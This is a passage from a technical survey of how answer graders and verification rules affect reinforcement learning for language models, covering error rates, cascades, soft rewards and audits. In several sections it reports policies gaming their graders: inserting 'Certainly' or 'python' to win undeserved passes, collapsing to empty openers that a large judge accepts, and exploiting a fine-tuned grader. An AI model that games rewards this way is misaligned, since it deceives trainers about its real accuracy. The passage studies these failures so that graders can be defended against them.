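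A harder companion set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong graders had split three to two. CompassVerifier and gpt-oss-120b both scored 87.9% on it, Math-Verify scored 76.0% and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. However, 709 of the responses are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. Math-Verify scored higher than GPT-4o mostly because it rejects so many responses.

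### Rule first, then model

Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer and often reject a right one, it makes sense to trust their acceptances and review their rejections. In a cascade, the rule judges every response, and the model grader sees only those that the rule has rejected. If the rule has recall $R_r$ and false positive rate $F_r$, and the grader has recall $R_g$ and false positive rate $F_g$ on the responses it receives, the cascade has

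$$R = R_r + (1-R_r)\,R_g, \qquad F = F_r + (1-F_r)\,F_g$$

On the hardest of the four mathematics sets in Huang and colleagues' study, Math-Verify had a recall of 0.877, and General-Reasoner's grader recovered 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify missed. The formula predicts a combined recall of 0.98, and they measured 0.976.

Even a poor grader can help in this cascade. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, though roughly a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The cascade still gained about three points of recall and kept its precision at about 98%, because Math-Verify had already accepted most of the correct answers. In general science, Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers, so many more verdicts depend on the grader and its false positives would matter more.

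TinyV is a grader designed for this position. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers that a rule would reject. TinyV outputs only "True" or "False", because a version that wrote out its analysis first was too slow. It increased training time by 6%. Huang and colleagues' cascade, whose grader writes out its reasoning, added 25.7% to the training time of runs that took about three days on 32 GPUs.

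Li and colleagues recommend a different pairing, in which a lenient general-purpose model screens the responses and a strict specialised model then checks those that pass. This should reduce false positives, but they did not try it in training.

### What better grading bought in training

In the main comparisons, replacing a matching rule with a model grader, or using both, raised accuracy by two to four points. The rewards below are all pass-fail, except for Ma and colleagues' adjustments for length and failed extraction.

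| Experiment | Test | Rule | With a model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO | ExamQA | 22.6% | 25.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, cascade | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, cascade | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4% | 45.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, cascade | Four mathematics benchmarks | 51.8% | 54.5% |

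Ma and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the grader, because both runs used the same data for 120 steps. The policy trained with the rule stopped improving at about step 60, while the one trained with the grader continued to improve. The gains from using the grader were smaller on the other tests, at 1.5 points (three questions) on GPQA-Diamond and 0.4 points on both SuperGPQA and mathematics. The difference in agreement with Gemini was much larger. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the rule accepted 22.2% and the grader 78.7%, although the grader had an advantage because it had learned from Gemini's verdicts.

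General-Reasoner's headline results are larger because they also include the effect of the new questions and of reinforcement learning itself. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, including from 46.6% to 57.8% in health, 25.5% to 32.1% in law and 57.1% to 67.2% in economics. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 55.4%, 31.3% and 67.1% in those subjects, so the advantage over ordinary post-training was 2.4 points in health and less than one point in law and economics. The tests were all multiple choice, so they are weak evidence of whether the policy writes better free-form answers.

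Su and colleagues tested free-form answers on 6,000 exam questions from ExamQA. Across three training algorithms and two graders, rewards based on a model's binary verdict scored 1.8 to 3.1 points higher than exact match, and soft scores from the same graders added more. With GRPO, exact match did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, which reached 23.1%. One weakness is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked the final test and was also one of the two graders and the teacher of the other. Any tendency to accept certain wrong answers would therefore raise both the reward and the test score. However, its verdicts agreed strongly with human ones on a sample of 500.

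TinyV's average gain comes mostly from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues compiled from 250 questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B improved by only 0.2 points on the other three benchmarks combined. The training questions were also ones on which the rule had made mistakes. TinyV therefore seems to help most with the kind of answer that the rule wrongly rejected, which is encouraging for subjects where most answers are of that kind. In the same study, the rule marked every response wrong for about half of the questions early in training, and re-grading by larger models lowered this to 35%. The rule's mistakes were therefore the only reason that roughly 15% of the questions had provided no training signal.

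A more accurate grader does not always produce a better policy, though accuracy clearly matters when graders are weak. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with graders of different quality. Those that scored higher on VerifyBench produced larger gains, while weak ones could leave the policy worse than before. Among reasonable graders, accuracy is less closely tied to the policy's performance. On a sample of the mathematics data that Huang and colleagues used for training, General-Reasoner's grader recovered 80% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered 50%, yet the policies they trained averaged 57.0% and 57.3%, respectively. On the AIME 2024 competition, a cascade with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the untrained grader and 15.3% for the rule alone.

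Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the untrained grader. On answers the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with it peaked at 55.6%, barely above the result with the rule, and then got worse because it had learned to exploit the grader.

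## What grading errors do to training

A grader's error rate poorly predicts how much it will harm training, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader showed. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow training, while undeserved passes that the policy can learn to obtain may stall or reverse it.

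### How random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on the question or the wording. Let $a$ be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, and $b$ the false negative rate, the share of right answers that fail. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the difference between them is

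$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. Statisticians know $J$ as Youden's index. RLOO only subtracts an average from the rewards, so random errors multiply its expected update by $J$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. If a share $c$ of the responses is correct, the pass rate is $q = a + Jc$, and the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

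$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Gupta and Joshi's comparison of two checkers on MATH-500 shows how much this matters. The last two columns of the table below give the GRPO advantage gap from the formula above.

| Checker | $a$ | $b$ | $J$ | Gap if half of responses are correct | Gap if one in ten is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rule | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
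| Model grader | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

On the harder question, the model grader's gap is less than a third of the perfect checker's, and 78% of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction because a right answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this leads over a long run. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a right or a wrong response, and the share $w$ of wrong responses changes as

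$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} \, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, wrong responses die out, and the errors affect only how long that takes. At zero nothing changes on average, and below zero wrong responses take over. The model also implies that a question the policy never answers correctly stays unsolved, however good the checker.

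Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificially flipped rewards. As predicted, validation accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. At the same $J$, however, false positives did more damage than false negatives. With $J = 0.3$, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. This may be because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most responses are wrong, accepting some of them raises the standard deviation, which shrinks every advantage.

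$J$ can be negative on individual questions even if it is 0.9 across the whole data set. If the reference answer is wrong and matches a mistake the policy often makes, the checker rejects every right answer ($b = 1$) and accepts that mistake, so $J = -a$ for that question.

### When random errors lower the final result

The conclusion that random errors only slow training down assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Real runs stop at a fixed budget, and many include the penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The errors weaken the reward's push towards right answers, so the penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

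The proof does not show that the loss is large. For a policy that starts at 20% accuracy, with a penalty weight of 1, the paper's formula gives a final accuracy of about 68% with a perfect checker and 41% with the MATH-500 model grader. With a weight of 0.1, both exceed 99.9%. Since developers often use weights well below 0.1, the penalty alone probably explains little of the loss in most runs.

Gupta and Joshi measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. With $J = 0.5$, Qwen3-0.6B reached 65.9% on GSM8K instead of 74.3%. With $J = 0.3$, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing on MATH, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. These runs had a fixed length and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of an update. They note that restoring this limit in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so some of the damage may come from the training setup.

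If the error rates are known, El Mansouri and colleagues can correct the reward $r$:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, but it does not identify which verdicts were mistaken. If the same pair of error rates is used for every question, the subtraction cancels within each group, and the division makes the reward stronger relative to the penalty. GRPO's scaling would cancel the division too, so the correction for GRPO also uses an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

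With real reward models, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K for two small policies trained without GRPO's scaling, but only 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming tasks. Estimating the rates used a fifth of the training questions, about 1,500 for GSM8K. The wrong answers used in the estimate were correct answers with altered numbers. A policy's own mistakes may be more convincing, which would make the estimate of $a$ too low. The formula also assumes that errors are random. Zhu and Kang found that when reference answers are wrong, a correction of this kind can fail even with the true rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested one against errors that a policy can exploit.

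### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the response, such as a format, a phrase or a particular kind of nearly correct answer. The policy can learn to avoid whatever causes undeserved failures and to produce whatever causes undeserved passes. If it learns to produce undeserved passes, $a$ rises during training, so a value measured beforehand soon becomes inaccurate.

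In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by having models add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task simple enough to check perfectly. They introduced one error at a time into an exact checker and trained two base models for 500 steps, using four responses to each question. They then tested the models on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table shows their accuracy after training, as scored by the exact checker.

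| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
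| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives were surprisingly mild. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words. (If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, though, the policy has no way round it and learns nothing there.)

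The plateaus occur because answers in the same group stop receiving different rewards. When the checker accepted near misses, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed, so most groups had identical rewards and provided no training signal. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the policy learned to put it at the start of otherwise sensible solutions, which then passed whether or not the arithmetic was correct.

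With "python", the policy inserted the word and also began to write code-like text and invent the output. The reward reinforced this in place of calculation. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure each trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that initial responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. They trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word triggers, each present in 5% to 15% of its initial responses.

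Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One that appeared in 12.8% of responses (conditional advantage -0.13) brought accuracy down to 2%. Another with almost the same conditional advantage (-0.14) appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and accuracy still reached 89%. The rarer phrase faded as the policy learned to solve problems without it. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct work and end in a plateau.

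The same faulty checker can thus be harmless for one policy and ruin training for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned an undeserved pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the trigger. A correct answer always passes, so the policy still has an incentive to solve the problem when the trigger is unreliable.

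The initial error rate does not reliably predict collapse, which occurred even when the false positive rate was very low at first and $J$ was therefore close to 1. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the policy learned to estimate consistently too high or too low. The formula for $J$ treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass, but a policy can exploit a single kind of wrong answer that always passes.

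Using the exact checker on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the exact checker on every second step, and in most cases the policy still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The three outcomes also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so they are not limited to small models.

### When graders accept empty answers

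*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the grading error arose without being deliberately introduced. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 30,000 general questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, which was given both the question and the reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its outputs were the same generic opening phrase, with no reasoning or answer, yet the grader marked about 90% of its outputs correct.

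They then gave a range of graders ten such content-free inputs on five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter grader accepted 66.8% on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Graders built for this purpose generally did better. Ma and colleagues' grader averaged 9.7%, but on one set of competition problems it accepted a single phrase 87% of the time. Larger models were not reliably safer, and asking the grader to reason first sometimes made it accept more of these inputs. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false positives on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On the broader NaturalReasoning questions, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader for such subjects often needs the question anyway.

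Retraining the grader worked much better on these fixed tests. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses, each cut off after the first sentence and labelled incorrect, to Su and colleagues' 160,000 grading examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader accepted 0.1% of the content-free inputs on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its accuracy on Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench was 94.5%, compared with 95.0% for Su and colleagues' original grader. Zhao and colleagues did not report training a policy against the new grader, and a policy might find other responses that it wrongly accepts.

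Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tested a retrained grader during reinforcement learning. With the original grader, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, and most of them settled into empty outputs within about 170 steps. Retraining the grader on inputs known to fool it reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two data sets. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining therefore fixes known weaknesses and makes new ones harder to find, but it does not guarantee that none remain.

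### When an imperfect checker is good enough

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seems to contradict these collapses. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others, with three unit tests per problem. To add errors, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of responses. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the test score by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. The true losses could be larger, because there were so few problems and runs. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

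The way they added the errors accounts for much of this tolerance. Inverting a whole group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p = 0.2$ the policy still gets 60% of the normal signal on average. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so they had no consistent pattern for the policy to learn. Errors in grading individual responses do more harm because they disrupt the ranking of responses within a group. Inverting the grades of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

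Plesner and colleagues' experiments with real model graders look more like the collapses. Training with a 30-billion-parameter grader, which predicted test results without running the code, reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the grader's reward kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The paper says that persistent blind spots were not tested, and the claim in its title is fair only for errors that the policy cannot learn to exploit.

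Some natural grading errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with unit tests that accept some faulty programs. The share of undeserved passes did not grow, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems was practically unchanged. However, these averages hid the fact that close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in certain tasks.

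Random errors are not always safe either, and a tolerance measured on one model may not hold for another. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards inverted for only 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Measuring errors on the policy's own outputs

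Almost all of these controlled tests use mathematics, code or synthetic tasks, where an exact checker can measure true accuracy. Plesner and colleagues' small trial on graduate-level science is an exception, but it used multiple-choice questions and ran each setting only once. Someone training a model to diagnose patients has no published error rate to use and would have to measure the grader's errors directly.

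*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training log cannot reveal which passes are undeserved, even if it contains a complete record of questions, responses, verdicts and model parameters. Suppose a grader accepts "acute kidney injury" for the patient with interstitial nephritis. The log would show the same verdict and the same update whether or not the examiner meant that answer to pass. Identifying undeserved passes therefore requires outside information about correctness. Other model graders supply less of it than their number suggests, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

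A practical way to audit a grader is to sample accepted and rejected responses separately, have experts label them, and scale the results by the pass rate. In an invented example, the reward rises by 50% while accuracy falls.

| | Early audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that pass | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong answers among the passes | 10% | 50% |
| Right answers among the failures | 20% | 20% |
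| False positive rate $a$ | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| False negative rate $b$ | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| $J$ | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| True accuracy | 62% | 47% |

In the early audit, wrong passes make up 6% of all responses and wrong failures 32%, so $a = 6/38 \approx 0.16$. $J$ is still positive in the later audit, although accuracy has fallen by 15 points. A positive value guarantees progress only if the errors are random, so the auditors should also read the wrong passes and check what they have in common. If most of them share a phrase, a format or a type of vague answer, the policy has probably found a trigger.

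Moya and colleagues explain why such a problem can make itself worse. Undeserved passes contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all passes, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The researchers also used audit labels to adjust the update directly. In an experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness even though they audited only some responses.

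Each audit has to use fresh outputs from the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Reference answers should help, but Gupta and Joshi found little direct evidence on how the errors of graders that have them change during training. The timing of the audit also matters. Egashira and colleagues' policies learned to exploit the tolerance for near misses in only about 50 steps, while the reward in Huang and colleagues' run diverged from true accuracy near step 450. An audit at the start of training would have missed both problems, and one at the end would have found them too late.

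Regular audits don't need to be large. If the grader's true rates were those from MATH-500, labeling 200 right and 200 wrong responses would give an estimate of $J$ of about 0.50 ± 0.08. That is precise enough to detect a fall like the one in the table, though a sample of this size could still miss a rare trigger in its first few steps.

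## Soft rewards that measure closeness to the gold answer

When every response in a group fails, a pass-fail reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, even if the grader makes no mistakes and one answer is close. A soft reward is meant to provide a signal in such groups by scoring how close each answer is to the reference.

### How often a group has no reward differences

If each of $G$ responses passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that they all pass or all fail is

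$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one response passes | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question that the policy gets right 95% of the time also wastes 66% of its groups of eight. Real data sets mix very easy and very hard questions, so they waste a larger share of groups than their average pass rate suggests.

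Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how often rewards differed within groups of eight search-query rewrites from a small model. With a pass-fail reward for retrieving a document that contains the answer, rewards differed in only 6.5% of groups. Every rewrite failed in about 18% of groups, so every rewrite must have succeeded in most of the others. A finer score, based mainly on how many useful documents appeared and how high they ranked, raised the share of usable groups, those with differing rewards, to 41.4%.

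The finer score did not produce a useful rewriter, though. After training on it, the model put a document containing the answer in the top three results for 71.94% of questions, compared with 71.91% when searching with the original question and 67.96% after training on the pass-fail reward. Adding a score based on experts' criteria raised the result to as much as 74.0% but hardly changed the share of usable groups, so reward differences, though necessary for learning, must also favour better answers.

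This qualifies the advice in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, to make rewards continuous wherever possible because pass-fail rewards give the policy no credit for partial progress. Developers can also get more reward differences without changing the reward, either by sampling larger groups, which takes proportionally more computing, or by choosing questions of suitable difficulty. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 attempts at each question and kept the questions that their policy answered correctly at least 2.5% of the time, but no more than 10% for the harder source and 50% for the easier one. This filtering improved their search agent further, but it discards the hardest questions, where a soft reward might have helped most.

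### What counts as close

A model grader already produces one kind of soft score. Before it outputs its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and Su and colleagues use these probabilities as the reward:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\phi(1)}{\pi_\phi(0) + \pi_\phi(1)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi(1)$ and $\pi_\phi(0)$ are the grader's probabilities of answering "correct" and "incorrect". The score measures the grader's confidence that the answer matches, which is not quite the same as how much of the answer is right. A grader could be certain that a half-right answer fails. (This differs from a reference-probability reward, which uses no grader.)

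Word overlap is cheaper. Token F1, a standard measure in question answering, combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the kidney patient, the reference is "acute interstitial nephritis". The correct paraphrase B, "drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis", shares one of its three words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 1/3 and F1 is 0.33. The wrong answer D, "acute glomerulonephritis", shares one of its two words with the reference. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.40. The table compares F1 with exact match and with invented probabilities from a competent grader.

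| Response | Exact match: reward | GRPO advantage | F1: reward | GRPO advantage | Grader probability: reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acute interstitial nephritis | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.72 | 0.99 | +1.15 |
| B: drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis | 0 | -0.58 | 0.33 | -0.65 | 0.85 | +0.78 |
| C: acute kidney injury | 0 | -0.58 | 0.33 | -0.65 | 0.30 | -0.64 |
| D: acute glomerulonephritis | 0 | -0.58 | 0.40 | -0.42 | 0.05 | -1.29 |

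F1 penalizes the correct paraphrase more than exact match does, and penalizes the wrong diagnosis less. The result is worse in a group without A, the kind of group soft rewards are supposed to help with. If the four responses are B, C and two copies of D, exact match gives no update. F1 gives both copies of D an advantage of +1 and gives B and C -1, so the policy learns to make the wrong diagnosis.

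Word overlap also ignores how words fit together. If the gold answer is "acute interstitial nephritis", then "Not acute interstitial nephritis" gets an F1 of 0.86, higher than the 0.80 for the incomplete "acute nephritis". F1 is more sensible for names, where a missing middle name lowers the score a little and a different person's name usually scores zero, than for medical terms, many of which share words with the conditions that doctors most need to distinguish from them.

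Some answers lie on an ordered scale, and the reward can then fall with distance from the reference. For a scale with $K$ levels, a reference level $k^*$ and an answer $k$, a simple version is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|k - k^*|}{K-1}$$

Suppose a policy assigns emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, and the reference is level 2. If the reward drops by 0.25 for each level of error, an answer of level 3 earns 0.75 and level 5 earns 0.25, whereas F1 would score both answers the same. This reward penalizes errors in both directions equally, but treating an urgent patient too late is usually worse than treating a stable one too early.

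Distance scores can also encourage answers in the middle of the scale. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance of level 1, a 20% chance of level 3 and a 40% chance of level 5. Answering level 3 earns 0.60 on average and either extreme earns 0.50, so training favours level 3 even though it is the least likely of the three. A pass-fail reward would favour the extremes, which would each earn 0.40 on average, compared with 0.20 for level 3.

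There is little direct evidence on ordinal rewards. The closest test in Bansal and colleagues' study used a reward that rises in steps with the proportion of relevant documents found. It produced reward differences in 17.5% of groups, and the trained rewriter reached 68.54% on the top-three measure, barely higher than the pass-fail version.

### Grader probabilities in training

The main evidence for grader-probability rewards comes from Su and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 30,000 ExamQA questions. The grader was either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on its verdicts. The main training set excluded the questions used to collect those verdicts.

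They compared three algorithms. REINFORCE, the simple method that RLOO extends, weights each response's update by its reward without subtracting a group average. The untrained policy had 15.0% accuracy on the test questions.

| Algorithm | Matching rule | 72B grader, binary | 72B grader, soft | 7B grader, binary | 7B grader, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 26.6% | 30.3% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
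| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

Soft scores beat binary verdicts from the same grader in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. (The paper's text gives a narrower range, 2.2 to 5.0.) The average gain was 3.9 points in the humanities and 2.7 in the applied sciences, which include medicine. The small grader did at least as well as its teacher with two of the three algorithms, so the method does not need a 72-billion-parameter model in memory throughout training. GRPO was unstable with four responses per question, so it used eight while the other algorithms used four. The results are therefore not a fair comparison of the algorithms.

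The advantage of soft scores did not extend to mathematics. On school problems with long reference answers, the difference between soft and binary rewards ranged from -0.8 to +0.8 points. Su and colleagues suggest in their 2025 preprint that mathematical answers are easy enough to match that the grader is nearly certain, so the two rewards differ little. Their data support this, since only 266 (8.9%) of 3,000 soft scores recorded during training on another mathematics set lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

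Results varied more with other starting models. With RLOO, soft scores from the large grader raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 23.3% to 26.8% on ExamQA, but those from the small grader added only 0.8 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 10.5% and 10.6% with soft scores from the two graders, barely above the 9.8% it reached with the matching rule. When trained on mathematics, it reached 49.3% with the rule, but only 40.6% with the small grader's soft scores and 23.1% with its binary ones.

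The preprint also includes a fourth algorithm, REINFORCE++, which the published ExamQA results leave out. With this algorithm, soft scores led to worse results than binary verdicts when the grader was large (28.8% against 30.3%) and nearly the same results when it was small (29.0% against 29.1%). Developers can therefore expect soft scores to add a few points in some settings and none in others. Each setting has only one reported score, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

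Model grading's advantage over the rule grew with the training set. When the set increased from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with the small grader rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. The preprint describes the rule as checking whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer. This would reward a policy for listing several candidate answers, which might explain the fall, although the published paper describes the rule as exact match.

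These runs are weak evidence for soft scores specifically, because according to the preprint they used binary rewards. The two versions also differ on another pair of RLOO runs, in which the small grader beat the rule by about 10 points on NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct. The preprint describes the grader's reward as binary and the published paper describes it as soft, but both report the same results.

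### Why the soft score should not change the average update

There is a puzzle in the ExamQA results. Su and colleagues define the binary reward as a verdict sampled from the grader. If the grader gives an answer a probability $s$ of being correct, the sampled verdict is 1 with probability $s$ and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verdict}] = s, \qquad \text{Var}[\text{verdict}] = s(1-s)$$

The soft reward is $s$. The REINFORCE and RLOO updates are linear in the rewards, so for the same responses, the soft reward and the sampled verdict give the same expected update. For example, a wrong answer with a score of 0.05 gets a soft reward of 0.05 every time, while the sampled verdict gives it 1 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. Groups in which every sampled verdict is "incorrect" provide no signal, but the occasional passes make up for this on average. With these two algorithms, soft scores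 therefore only remove the noise from sampling the verdict and, on average, add no information about which answers are better.

Less noise can still help in a run of fixed length, because the policy makes more reliable progress from the same questions. How much it helps depends on how often the grader is unsure. If each of the mathematics scores above that falls between 0.1 and 0.9 is treated as the midpoint of its range, sampling adds about 0.016 to the variance of the reward. That is only about a tenth of the binary reward's total variance, which is roughly 0.17. ExamQA answers are probably more ambiguous, but the paper does not give the distribution of their scores. If lower noise is the whole explanation, averaging many sampled verdicts for each response should produce the same gain as the soft score. Su and colleagues tried multiple verdicts only for evaluation, where they made little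 difference.

The argument does not hold for GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation is not linear. A group of wrong answers whose sampled verdicts are all 0 produces no update, but the same group with slightly different soft scores produces a full-sized update. The argument would also fail if the software took the grader's more likely verdict instead of sampling. A score of 0.45 would then always become 0, and the soft reward would contain information that the binary one lacks.

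Some of the gain may come from the evaluator, because the small grader learned from the large one, which also scored the final test. Binary training has the same problem, but a less noisy reward could help the policy learn everything faster, including the evaluator's mistakes. On 500 responses, the evaluator disagreed with human judges on 7% overall and 11% in the applied sciences, which is more than the typical gain from soft scoring. Su and colleagues report agreement by subject but not by training reward, so their figures don't show whether the evaluator overrated policies trained on soft scores more than those trained on binary ones.

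Tests on other benchmarks are less vulnerable to a lenient evaluator. On three general multiple-choice benchmarks, a policy trained with soft scores from the small grader averaged 34.0%, compared with 31.7% for one trained with the matching rule. This supports using a model grader, but the comparison included no policy trained on binary verdicts. To isolate the benefit of soft scoring, a developer would have to train policies on soft scores and on binary verdicts, several times each, and have human experts or an unrelated model mark the results.

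### When word overlap helps and when it hurts

Word overlap does change the average update, because it can give credit to near misses that get none under exact match. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared exact match with word overlap using GRPO. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several linked facts. The reward was either exact match, token F1, or F1 plus a format floor, which gives 0.1 to a properly formatted answer that shares no words with the reference. They ran each version with three random seeds and groups of five responses.

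The table shows the average exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks for each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The untrained policy scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| F1 with format floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

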